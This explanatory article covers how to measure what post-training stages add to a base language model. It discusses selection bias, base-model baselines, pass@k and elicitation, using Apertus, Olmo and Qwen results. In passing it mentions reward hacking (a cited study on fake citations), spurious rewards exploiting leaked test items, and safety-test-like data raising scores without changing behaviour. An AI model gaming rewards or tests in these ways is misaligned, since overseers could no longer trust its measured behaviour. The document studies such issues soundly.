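# Measuring what post-training adds to a base model, and how data selection biases the measurement

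## What are the stages after pretraining, and what does it mean to say that one of them added something?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. In pretraining, the first of two broad steps in building one, developers train the network only to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, papers, code and other text. The base model is the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, at the end of this step. It continues text fluently, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training is what developers then do to the base model so that it follows instructions, declines some requests and works through hard problems before answering.

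We can measure what post-training adds by testing the model before and after and taking the difference. This often works, but it sometimes goes wrong because people mean different things by "added" and because developers rarely pick post-training data at random. They pick problems that the model fails, or problems that resemble the tests they care about, and the reason for the choice then affects the score. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, reports that the second version of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, averaged 48 on its developers' post-training evaluations, up from 35 for the first version, with most of pretraining unchanged. We can't tell from the 13-point gain alone whether it came from a better method, better data or a closer fit between data and tests.

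### From base model to assistant

Apertus 1.5 is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. It is a good case to follow because Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, document the whole pipeline and release the weights saved at the end of each post-training stage. Their smaller model has 8 billion parameters. It starts from Apertus 1.0, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, and is trained on roughly 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio.

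Many pipelines also include mid-training, which is more next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully curated mix. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained them on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The team included instructions and worked reasoning in that mix to prepare for post-training. Olmo 3 Base is the checkpoint released after mid-training and further training on long documents. Any gain over it is therefore measured against a model already trained on some instructions.

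Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model is given prompts paired with the responses it should give and learns to reproduce each response token by token. The text part of the Apertus mixture has 3.7 million examples, some of which include a reasoning trace, a derivation written by another model, before the answer. SFT can also weaken an ability the model already had. After the 8B model was trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens, its score on RULER, a test of retrieval from long inputs, fell from 54.8 to 8.3 at an input length of 262,144 tokens, while its short-input scores held steady. Xu and colleagues added a round of SFT on long inputs to address the loss.

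In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on answers it samples itself rather than on supplied responses. A program checks the answers, and the update makes those that pass more probable. For Apertus, the program compares a mathematical result with the known one, runs code against test cases, or checks that a response obeys a stated constraint. The 8B run took 480 update steps and about a million sampled answers.

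Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better, so it can improve qualities that no program can check. Apertus uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each prompt, the current 8B model writes 12 responses, a second model scores them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. The update raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting checkpoint.

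Safety training is defined more by its purpose than by its method, and developers do it at several stages. The Apertus SFT data include refusals, and the preference prompts include safety prompts. A short final stage trains the 8B model to follow the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles. The model responds to one of 8,354 safety prompts, and a judge model compares the response with the charter and writes feedback. The developers then compute the probability of each token in that response with the feedback added to the prompt, and train the model to match those probabilities without the feedback.

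Developers do not agree on the order of the stages (preference training comes before RLVR in Olmo 3 and after it in Apertus) or on where one ends. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, defines a stage broadly as any identifiable step that substantively changes the model. For measurement, it helps to use a stricter definition that requires each stage to have its own data, objective and compute. Xu and colleagues count both rounds of SFT as one stage, so the collapse on long inputs and the attempt to repair it fall within the same stage.

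They report these scores for the 8B model, with reasoning traces switched off at test time:

| Evaluation | After SFT | + RLVR | + preference training | + charter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying formatting constraints) | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, scored by a judge model) | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
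| Charter alignment | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Average of 37 benchmarks | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 |

Preference training did not use the charter, yet it raised charter alignment by 22.5 points. The stage designed to improve charter alignment raised it by 9.9 points and lowered MATH by 3.2. A stage's name is a poor guide to its effects. Xu and colleagues state that the difference between adjacent columns isolates what the stage in between contributes, which is correct for one meaning of "contributes".

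### A stage as a treatment

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, has a notation for these meanings. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies it across language-model development. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it is useful for its framing. It treats any decision a developer makes, such as changing a data mixture or adjusting alignment, as an intervention. A is the choice, X is the context and Y is the outcome. Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if the developer set A to a, whether or not that happened. The effect of choosing a instead of a′ is the average of Y(a) − Y(a′).

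When the choice is whether to run a stage, we need only two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score with the stage, and Y(0) is the score of the same starting checkpoint without it. The stage effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Apertus reports AlpacaEval scores of 32.7 with preference training and 20.6 without it, so the effect of that stage is 12.1 points.

A doctor can never observe both outcomes, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, but a model developer can, by copying the checkpoint and post-training only one copy. Outsiders can also compare both outcomes when a release is fully open. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, comes with checkpoints from pretraining through reinforcement learning. When a commercial model is available only through an interface, outsiders cannot observe Y(0), the outcome without post-training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward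 Hacking?* (2026) runs its main tests on open checkpoints because comparisons among closed models cannot separate the effect of post-training from other differences between the models.

The notation also requires a choice of estimand, the exact quantity that an estimate should capture. "The effect of preference training on IFEval" is not specific enough to be one. Online DPO added 3.8 points to the Apertus 8B model's score when applied after RLVR, and 5.9 when applied directly to the SFT checkpoint with eight responses per prompt instead of 12. Both figures are correct, but they assume different starting checkpoints. The outcome must be specified just as carefully. Frauen and colleagues describe an evaluation that relies on a judge model biased towards long responses. If the estimand is usefulness to people, scoring more responses with that judge only gives a more precise estimate of the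 wrong quantity.

Their main example of a misleading comparison involves a router, which sends each user's query to one of several models. If it sends the hard queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs. Query difficulty is then a confounder, something that influences both which treatment a unit gets (here, which model answers a query) and how well the unit scores.

Training data have the same problem. Suppose a developer has four families of mathematics problems, can train on only two, and picks the two on which the base model does worst. The outcome is the share of new problems in each family that the model solves. The numbers in the table are invented, and a single run would never produce both columns of scores.

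| Family | In the training data? | Y(0): % solved if left out | Y(1): % solved if included | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | yes | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Probability | yes | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Algebra | no | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | no | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The effect on the selected (ATT, short for average treatment effect on the treated) is the average gain over the two families the developer chose, or (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 points. The average effect (ATE) is the average gain over all four, or (30 + 20 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 15 points. The developer can use the ATT to judge whether training on those two families was worthwhile. To predict the effect of training on all four, the developer needs the ATE, because 25 would be too optimistic.

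Training raised the score on the families in the training data by 25 points, from 15% to 40%, and harmed no family. The other families were easier and started 60 points higher, at 75%. The final scores alone, 40% and 75%, make it look as though training lowered scores by 35 points.

If the developer picks two families at random, the choice no longer depends on difficulty. There are six possible draws. The apparent effect is −35 in one and +65 in another, but the average over all six is 15, which equals the ATE. Random selection therefore removes the bias but leaves noise, which shrinks as the pool grows.

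Actual pipelines tend to sort prompts by difficulty rather than at random. To decide which SFT prompts should carry a reasoning trace, Xu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each checkable prompt from an auxiliary model. They added a trace if the model failed all eight times and left the other prompts without one. Only 11.9% of prompts in one large mathematics set stayed without a trace, compared with 99% of the instruction-following prompts. Comparing the two groups in that mixture would therefore mean comparing hard prompts with easy ones, and largely mathematics with instruction following. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, reports that the developers used a similar filter to discard RLVR prompts that the model already passed too often.

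The Apertus scores and the invented table also differ in their unit, the thing that gets the treatment or goes without. For the Apertus scores, the unit is the whole model, which either went through the stage or did not. In the invented table, it is a piece of the training data, and the same reasoning applies to pieces as small as a single example. The choice of unit can change the answer. Suppose that training on any problems at all teaches the model only to put its final result where the checking program looks for it, and that this raises the score on every family by 10 points. The effect on the whole model is 10 points, but a comparison of included and left-out families finds no effect, even if a perfect lottery decided which to include, because the left-out families gained just as much. This can't happen in the invented table, which is built on the assumption that training on one family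 doesn't affect the others. That is a strong assumption for a network that uses the same weights for all problems. The advantage of using single examples as the unit is that one run contains thousands of them, while it provides only one observation of what a stage does to a whole model.

### Three questions behind one gain

In Frauen and colleagues' notation, an effect is always relative to an alternative, a′, and most confusion about post-training gains comes from not stating that alternative. A gain is the finished model's score minus another run's score, so its meaning depends on which run you compare it with.

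Subtracting the starting checkpoint's score from the finished model's score shows the total change from this run. The differences between adjacent columns of the Apertus scores measure this. A safety evaluator needs this number most, because people will use the finished model, and the evaluator has to know whether it has become more likely to help with something dangerous before asking what caused the change. A developer needs it to decide whether to release the model. It is less useful to a scientist because it combines the effects of the method, the data, the extra compute and chance variation in a single run.

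A separate question is what the training signal changed, beyond what the same amount of training would have changed without it. Answering this requires a comparison run with the same prompts and number of steps but an uninformative signal, such as RLVR with rewards assigned by coin toss. Ettinger and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that spurious rewards can be as effective as true ones if test items leaked into the mid-training data. Scientists need this comparison to claim that a method works. Developers need it to decide whether the signal is worth paying for; in the Apertus 8B preference run, a third of the machines were used only to score responses. Safety evaluators need it because a rise in refusals is weak evidence for a safety method if any further training would have produced the same rise.

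Xu and colleagues ran SFT on identical conversations with and without reasoning traces, and they describe the contrast as isolating reasoning supervision. But traces are long, so including them also increases the amount of training. In the multimodal pair, the run with traces processed 27.5 billion tokens in 3,290 updates, while the run without them processed 19.6 billion in 2,352. Some of the difference in scores may come from this additional training.

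The remaining question is what selecting the data changed compared with a random sample. Answering it means subtracting the result of a run that uses the same method on the same number of examples, drawn at random from the same pool. A developer can then decide whether filtering is worth the extra work, which for the Apertus traces included training an auxiliary model and sampling eight answers per prompt. A scientist wants to know whether a result will carry over to the next dataset. A safety evaluator worries that data resembling the safety test can raise the test score without changing behaviour on other prompts. Selection can enter even a careful pipeline. In the charter stage, Xu and colleagues compared four sets of prompts and kept the one that aligned the model best, so the 9.9 points reflect both the method and the choice of the best of four datasets.

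A developer who has all of these runs can split a gain into parts by subtracting one run's results from another's. Usually only the starting checkpoint already exists, so the other runs require more training. Frauen and colleagues note that retraining for every candidate data mixture is often infeasible in pretraining. Late post-training stages take much less compute. The Apertus charter stage took two hours on 32 nodes, and preference training of the 8B model took less than 12 hours on 24 nodes.

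## When does subtracting the base model's score give the right answer?

Most papers measure their gains by comparing the trained model with the checkpoint it started from. Both models answer the same questions, one or more times per question, and a program or a judge model scores the answers. The reported gain is the trained model's average score minus the starting checkpoint's.

For one actual run on one stated evaluation, subtracting the base model's score gives the total effect of the stage, up to noise in the two measurements. This works because we can measure Y(0), the score without the stage, directly. The saved checkpoint's weights stay the same while a copy trains, and taking a test doesn't change them, so the developer can test the checkpoint again years later, even on questions written after training began. In medicine, a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence because patients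 tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, and many would have improved without it. An economist who compares employment before and after a new law has a similar problem, because much else happened in the same year. Both need a control group to estimate what would have happened anyway.

Using the same questions for both models also reduces the noise. With one answer per question, let *b* be the share of questions that go from wrong to right and *f* the share that go from right to wrong. The gain is *b* − *f*, and its standard error over N questions is √((*b* + *f* − (*b* − *f*)²)/N). Suppose a model improves from 70% to 75% on 500 questions, with *b* = 10% and *f* = 5%. The standard error is 1.7 points, compared with 2.8 points if the two models had answered different sets of 500 questions.

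The argument applies to a single training run, not to the recipe behind it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights. The base model scored 77.2, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Subtracting the base score gives −1.0, −8.5 and −0.8, each correct for its own run, but anyone who had seen only the second run would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 seeds for each, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. By the same formula, comparing one recipe with the frozen base takes about half as many, because only the recipe's score varies between training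 runs. These seed counts are rough because they rely on the spread of only three runs.

### Prompts and answer formats

Most of the errors come from how developers test the base model. A program that looks for the final answer in a particular place may mark a base model's answer wrong if the model puts the right number somewhere else or carries on into a new question. Training that teaches only the format then looks like progress in mathematics.

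In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with the score in the model's official release or in an independent evaluation. Most of the papers reported baselines that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did when properly tested. The auditors suspect that the causes include poor prompt formats, weak parsing of answers, unsuitable sampling settings and tight output limits, all of which can be fixed without training.

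One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward, including random ones. It reported a baseline of about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model at 64.3%. Two other papers, *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero*, report 63.6% and 64.8%. The last column below subtracts the higher baseline from the trained model's reported score.

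| Reward | Reported baseline | Reported gain | Corrected baseline | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49 | 28.8 | 64.3 | about 14 |
| Agreement with the model's majority answer | 49 | 26.5 | 64.3 | about 11 |
| Correct format only | 49 | 16.4 | 64.3 | about 1 |

Rewarding format alone brought the model to roughly the score that a more careful test gives it without any training.

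However, the table mixes two test set-ups, because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not re-run the trained models. If a better set-up would also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the reported gains would be correct. Settling this requires testing the base and trained models in the same way, which Hochlehnert and colleagues did for three other reinforcement learning runs from the same base model. They found gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. This suggests that training on correct answers does help this model, by perhaps half as much as *Spurious Rewards* reported.

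Learning the format is a real gain for someone who will use the model with that exact prompt, and the fair comparison for that use gives both models the same prompt. A comparison of mathematical ability should instead give each model a prompt that suits it. These are different estimands, and a paper can estimate either one correctly, but it is a mistake to report a same-prompt gain as a gain in mathematical ability.

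Giving both models the same prompt can also put one at a disadvantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without their chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. They also cite earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math base models did better without one. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) tested models further pretrained on code. With a chat template and no examples, these models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, partly because they wrapped their answers in code. Much of the apparent loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. Some models trained heavily on code problems also answered multiple-choice questions with a number from the options when the scoring program expected a letter, which makes the training stage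 look worse than it was.

### Budgets, settings and seeds

A comparison also goes wrong if one model gets more attempts. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts will solve it at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time. Comparing its eight-attempt score with its own one-attempt score would therefore show a gain of 64 points without any training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring pattern in which the trained model is scored on its best of many attempts and the base model on one or a few. Averaging over many single attempts is harmless, because it reduces noise without raising the expected score, but papers sometimes report averages and best-of-many scores under similar names. Tu and colleagues ask developers to plot accuracy against the number of attempts for both models.

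Token limits matter for a similar reason. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy falls when the limit cuts answers off early. The published evaluations they surveyed used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. If training shortens a model's answers, more of them fit under a tight limit, and the score can rise even if the reasoning is no better.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems, 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. On AIME 2024, an American competition paper with 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computing clusters changed them by up to 8. The researchers recommend using at least ten seeds on tests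 this small.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models with one set-up. The three models below started from the same checkpoint, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. That checkpoint scored 28.7 on AIME 2024 and 22.3 on AIME 2025. Tu and colleagues independently re-ran the three models on AIME 2024. The gains are calculated only from Hochlehnert and colleagues' scores, so the checkpoint and the models trained from it were tested with the same set-up.

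| Model | Developers' score, 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | Gain, 2024 | Gain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 8.3 | 8.0 |

The two re-runs agree to within about three points, while the developers' scores are roughly 5 to 17 points higher. Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains across benchmarks for only one of the reinforcement learning runs from this checkpoint, DeepScaleR. Re-running an evaluation can also raise a score. Tu and colleagues measured one Nvidia model at 85.7 on AMC 2023, another competition set, where its developers had reported 79.3. They treat such gaps as evidence that scores depend on the set-up. The gaps alone don't measure how much the models gained over their starting checkpoints.

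Extra sampling seeds can't make up for having few problems. Ten seeds give a good estimate of how a model does on those 30 problems, but another year's exam could give a different answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret weaker gains on AIME 2025 as a sign that reinforcement learning overfits, but the evidence varies by model. LIMR, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, a gap well beyond the seed noise. FastCuRL, trained from the same checkpoint as the three models in the table, gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025, a difference that seed noise could explain.

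The older problems may also have been in the pretraining data. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct final answer for 58.0% of MATH-500 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. MATH-500 is much easier, which must explain part of the gap, but it is hard to finish an incomplete problem correctly without having seen it before. Subtracting the frozen base model's score removes the effect of leaked answers that both checkpoints can already recall, because those answers raise both scores. But if training makes memorised answers easier to produce, better recall will look like a gain in reasoning.

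### Answering more often

A training stage can raise accuracy by making a model decline fewer questions. For example, a starting model might answer 500 of 1,000 factual questions and get 200 right. If after training it does equally well on those 500 but also guesses on the other 500 and gets 50 right, accuracy over all questions rises from 20% to 25%, while wrong answers rise from 300 to 750. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which plain accuracy doesn't take into account.

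Tu and colleagues looked for this effect by counting unanswered questions and comparing accuracy on the questions that both models in a pair attempted. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, and DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning, left 81. Accuracy on the shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so in this case the change went beyond extra guessing. Among the smaller models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered and got 12.5% of the shared ones right. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces left only 102 unanswered, but its accuracy on the shared questions was lower, at 10.5%, and its stated confidence was further from its actual accuracy.

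The 14B comparison, however, does not measure a stage effect, because Hochlehnert and colleagues list the fine-tuned model's starting point as plain Qwen2.5-14B, not the Instruct version. The two models were trained separately from the same base, so some of the difference between them may come from the Instruct model's instruction tuning. Accuracy on shared questions also covers only the questions answered by the model that abstained more often, and those are probably easier.

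### Reading stage-by-stage scores

The Apertus scores allow the same subtraction at every stage. On IFEval, the three stages after SFT added 5.6, 3.8 and 0.4 points, which sum to the total change of 9.8. The sum always matches, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once.

Preference training added more when a version of it came directly after SFT, so those numbers aren't each stage's fixed contribution. The 0.4 from charter training comes from a single run, and a run with another seed might have given the opposite sign.

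Some tables compare models trained separately from the same base, even though they look like a sequence of stages. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 64.3, a reinforcement learning run from it called Oat-Zero scores 79.4, and Alibaba's own Instruct version scores 82.9. Subtracting the base model's score gives a valid total effect for each trained model, 15.1 points for Oat-Zero and 18.6 for Instruct. The 3.5-point difference between them is not the effect of any stage, because neither model was trained from the other. Hochlehnert and colleagues took such comparisons as evidence that instruction tuning still beats reinforcement learning. But Harmon and colleagues note that Alibaba also used reinforcement learning to train the 7B Instruct model, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better.

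### Losses inside a net gain

A net gain of five points could mean that 5% of answers improved and none got worse, or that 25% improved and 20% got worse. The average is the same, but users of the second model will notice many new mistakes. Harmon and colleagues counted both kinds of change for almost 30 pairs of models, each a trained model and its starting checkpoint, on close to 100 sub-benchmarks. After a correction for guessing, instruction tuning changed 8.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from right to wrong and 11.0% from wrong to right, so the net gain was only 2.8 points even though 19% of the answers changed.

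Their results also cover two successive training steps, from Qwen2.5-7B to its Instruct version and from there to OpenThinker3, which was trained further on reasoning traces. The figures are percentages of items, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

| Category | Lost, base to Instruct | Gained, base to Instruct | Lost, Instruct to OpenThinker3 | Gained, Instruct to OpenThinker3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
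| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 4.0 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 4.2 | 19.0 | 4.1 | 14.7 |
| Mathematics, free answer | 2.6 | 18.7 | 1.7 | 38.7 |

An average over these categories would mostly reflect mathematics and hide the losses in culture. Those losses call for some caution because the culture category contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. In liberal arts, instruction tuning lowered the overall score by less than a point, though about 12% of the items changed.

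The prompt also changed in the first step. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that supplies many of these items, the base model saw worked examples and answered without step-by-step reasoning, while the Instruct model had to reason first. Some of the 19.0% gained in multiple-choice mathematics may come from that difference. In the second step, both models were told to reason, so the figures are easier to interpret. Harmon and colleagues add that the answer to a lost item may still be in the model's weights but be harder to bring out with the test prompt.

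Guessing also produces gains and losses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks at random from its *k* options. If the model's accuracy is *a*, it gets (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions right by luck. To correct the losses, they multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers after training, then subtract the product. To correct the gains, they subtract the share of wrong answers before training times the share of lucky answers after training. The two corrections are equal, so the net gain stays the same unless the corrected gains or losses would fall below zero.

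The correction appears to be too small. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, knowing 60 answers and guessing the other 40. It gets 10 of the guesses right by luck and scores 70. If it takes the test again with its knowledge unchanged, 7.5 of those 10 lucky answers will be wrong on average, because a guess fails three times in four. The formula multiplies the 10 by the overall error rate of 30% and removes only 3, which leaves a false loss of 4.5%. The same calculation for liberal arts gives a false loss and a false gain of about 3.5 points each, over half of what the table reports for the first step. The true figure is probably lower, since real models tend to repeat the same wrong guess.

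Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against a stricter one that counts an item only when two runs with different seeds agree. The two measures correlated closely across sub-benchmarks, which supports the ranking of categories more than the exact percentages. A more direct check is to test the frozen base alone, twice, with different sampling seeds, count how many answers change in each direction, and compare those counts with the changes after training.

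### A protocol for a fair subtraction

1. Name both checkpoints and confirm that one was the starting point of the other.
2. Decide whether the claim is about one fixed prompt or about each model at its best. If it is the latter, put equal effort into the prompts and sampling settings of both models, and choose them on questions outside the test.
3. Give both models the same number of attempts, token limit, scoring program and hardware. Report how many answers hit the limit or failed to parse.
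4. Use at least ten sampling seeds on small tests, and calculate the standard error from the differences on individual questions. Include a test that appeared after the training data were collected.
5. Report unanswered questions, and give the items gained and lost alongside the net gain. Test the base twice to see how many items change without training.
6. Describe the result as the effect of this run. To claim an effect for the recipe, repeat the training with several seeds.

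## Did the stage add ability, or make existing ability easier to obtain?

A fair comparison of a model's scores before and after a training stage shows how large the gain is, but not whether the stage added an ability or made an existing one easier to obtain. Suppose a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and after training it succeeds in nine out of ten. Its expected single-attempt score on that problem rises by 80 points, but it could already solve the problem. Researchers call training that makes an existing ability easier to obtain "elicitation." If the base model had instead failed ten thousand times in a row, the gain would be about the same size, but the stage would seem to have added an ability.

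A developer who finds that a stage only makes existing ability easier to obtain may look to pretraining for the next large improvement. A safety evaluator has a more immediate worry, because if the base model already has a dangerous ability, leaving out the stage doesn't keep that ability from someone willing to sample many answers.

### Giving the model more attempts

The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. A single sample therefore missed more than half of the problems that Codex could solve with 100 samples.

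To estimate pass@k for one problem, draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With ten samples, one of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets, and 126 of them miss the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5.

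Chen and colleagues show that 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the success rate c/n and gives 0.41 here, is a biased estimate. It is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a curved function of p, so random errors in the success rate don't cancel out.

Here is the estimator at work on four problems, with invented counts from ten samples per problem.

| Problem | Base, correct of 10 | Trained, correct of 10 | Base pass@5 | Trained pass@5 |
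|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 0.996 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 0.917 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 5 | 0.728 | 0.625 |

The trained model's pass@1 is 50%, twice the base model's 25%. It is still ahead at k = 3 (57.5% against 55.6%) but falls behind at k = 4 (60% against 65.2%), and at k = 10 it reaches 75% while the base model reaches 100%. The curves cross because the trained model solves A and B on almost every attempt, so extra attempts add little, and it never solved D. Its failures on D are weak evidence that training removed the ability to solve it, because a model that solves D in 10% of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row 35% of the time.

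Sampling settings affect the curves too. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. More varied answers help at pass@100 because only one has to be right. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour one model at large k.

Guessing is also more likely to succeed when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts.

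A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the samples. A version of Codex with further fine-tuning solved 77.5% of the problems when Chen and colleagues used unit tests to pick the best of 100 samples. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% it solved with one sample. Most users have no unit tests for their questions, so a more reliable model helps them a lot even if it solves no new problems.

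### Do trained models solve new problems?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots these curves for models trained with RLVR and the checkpoints they started from, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, the starting checkpoints were base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. For programming and images, they had already been through instruction tuning or other fine-tuning.

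The trained models scored higher when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the starting checkpoints overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at k = 128. One trained model started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 but lost its lead. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 on them fell.

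A trained model can solve fewer problems overall and still solve some that the base model couldn't, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved almost every problem that the trained model did. They found a similar pattern in programming, where guesses can rarely pass all the unit tests.

For mathematics, the researchers read the solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model answered correctly at least once, 24 had at least one correct derivation. So did 5 of the 6 hardest AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. These checks suggest that the base model's successes at large k are mostly not lucky guesses, though the AIME sample is tiny.

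Both models received the same prompt without worked examples, which can make a base model look worse than it is, as with the mis-measured baselines discussed earlier. That would inflate the gain at small k, but it would only strengthen the finding at large k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's helped slightly but did not close the gap.

Yue and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. For two AIME problems, they used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, to measure how predictable the trained model's solutions are under the base model. The perplexity was about as low as for solutions the base model tends to write itself, so they conclude that the base model would be highly likely to generate the trained model's solutions.

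Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can stay low even when the base model would rarely take a crucial step. If the base model gives every token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.111. If it instead gives one crucial token a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 1.119, although the model would take that step about once in a thousand tries.

By contrast, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from R1, a stronger model, scored higher than its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that such training can transfer new ways of reasoning from the stronger model, while current RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

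The best-known reply is *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025), which argues that reinforcement learning, if continued long enough, lets a model solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. If so, short runs are weak evidence of what RLVR can do.

Long runs are also harder to carry out. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose score on competitive programming dropped sharply when training continued with the same settings. Resetting the optimiser and the reference policy fixed the problem. The reference policy is a saved copy of the model, and training penalises the model for drifting away from it. After a reset, the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards where it began.

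Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give clearer numbers on this side of the question in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, using an artificial task where they know everything the model has seen. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol rewrites, then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that goes one rewrite at a time is too long for that limit.

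The base model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rewrite steps into a single move. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", it might turn "bae" directly into "a". These merged moves became more common than single rewrites only after about 12,500 training iterations, which fits the claim that training length matters.

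Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar result when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model found valid compressed solutions that its starting checkpoint rarely found in 1,024 attempts.

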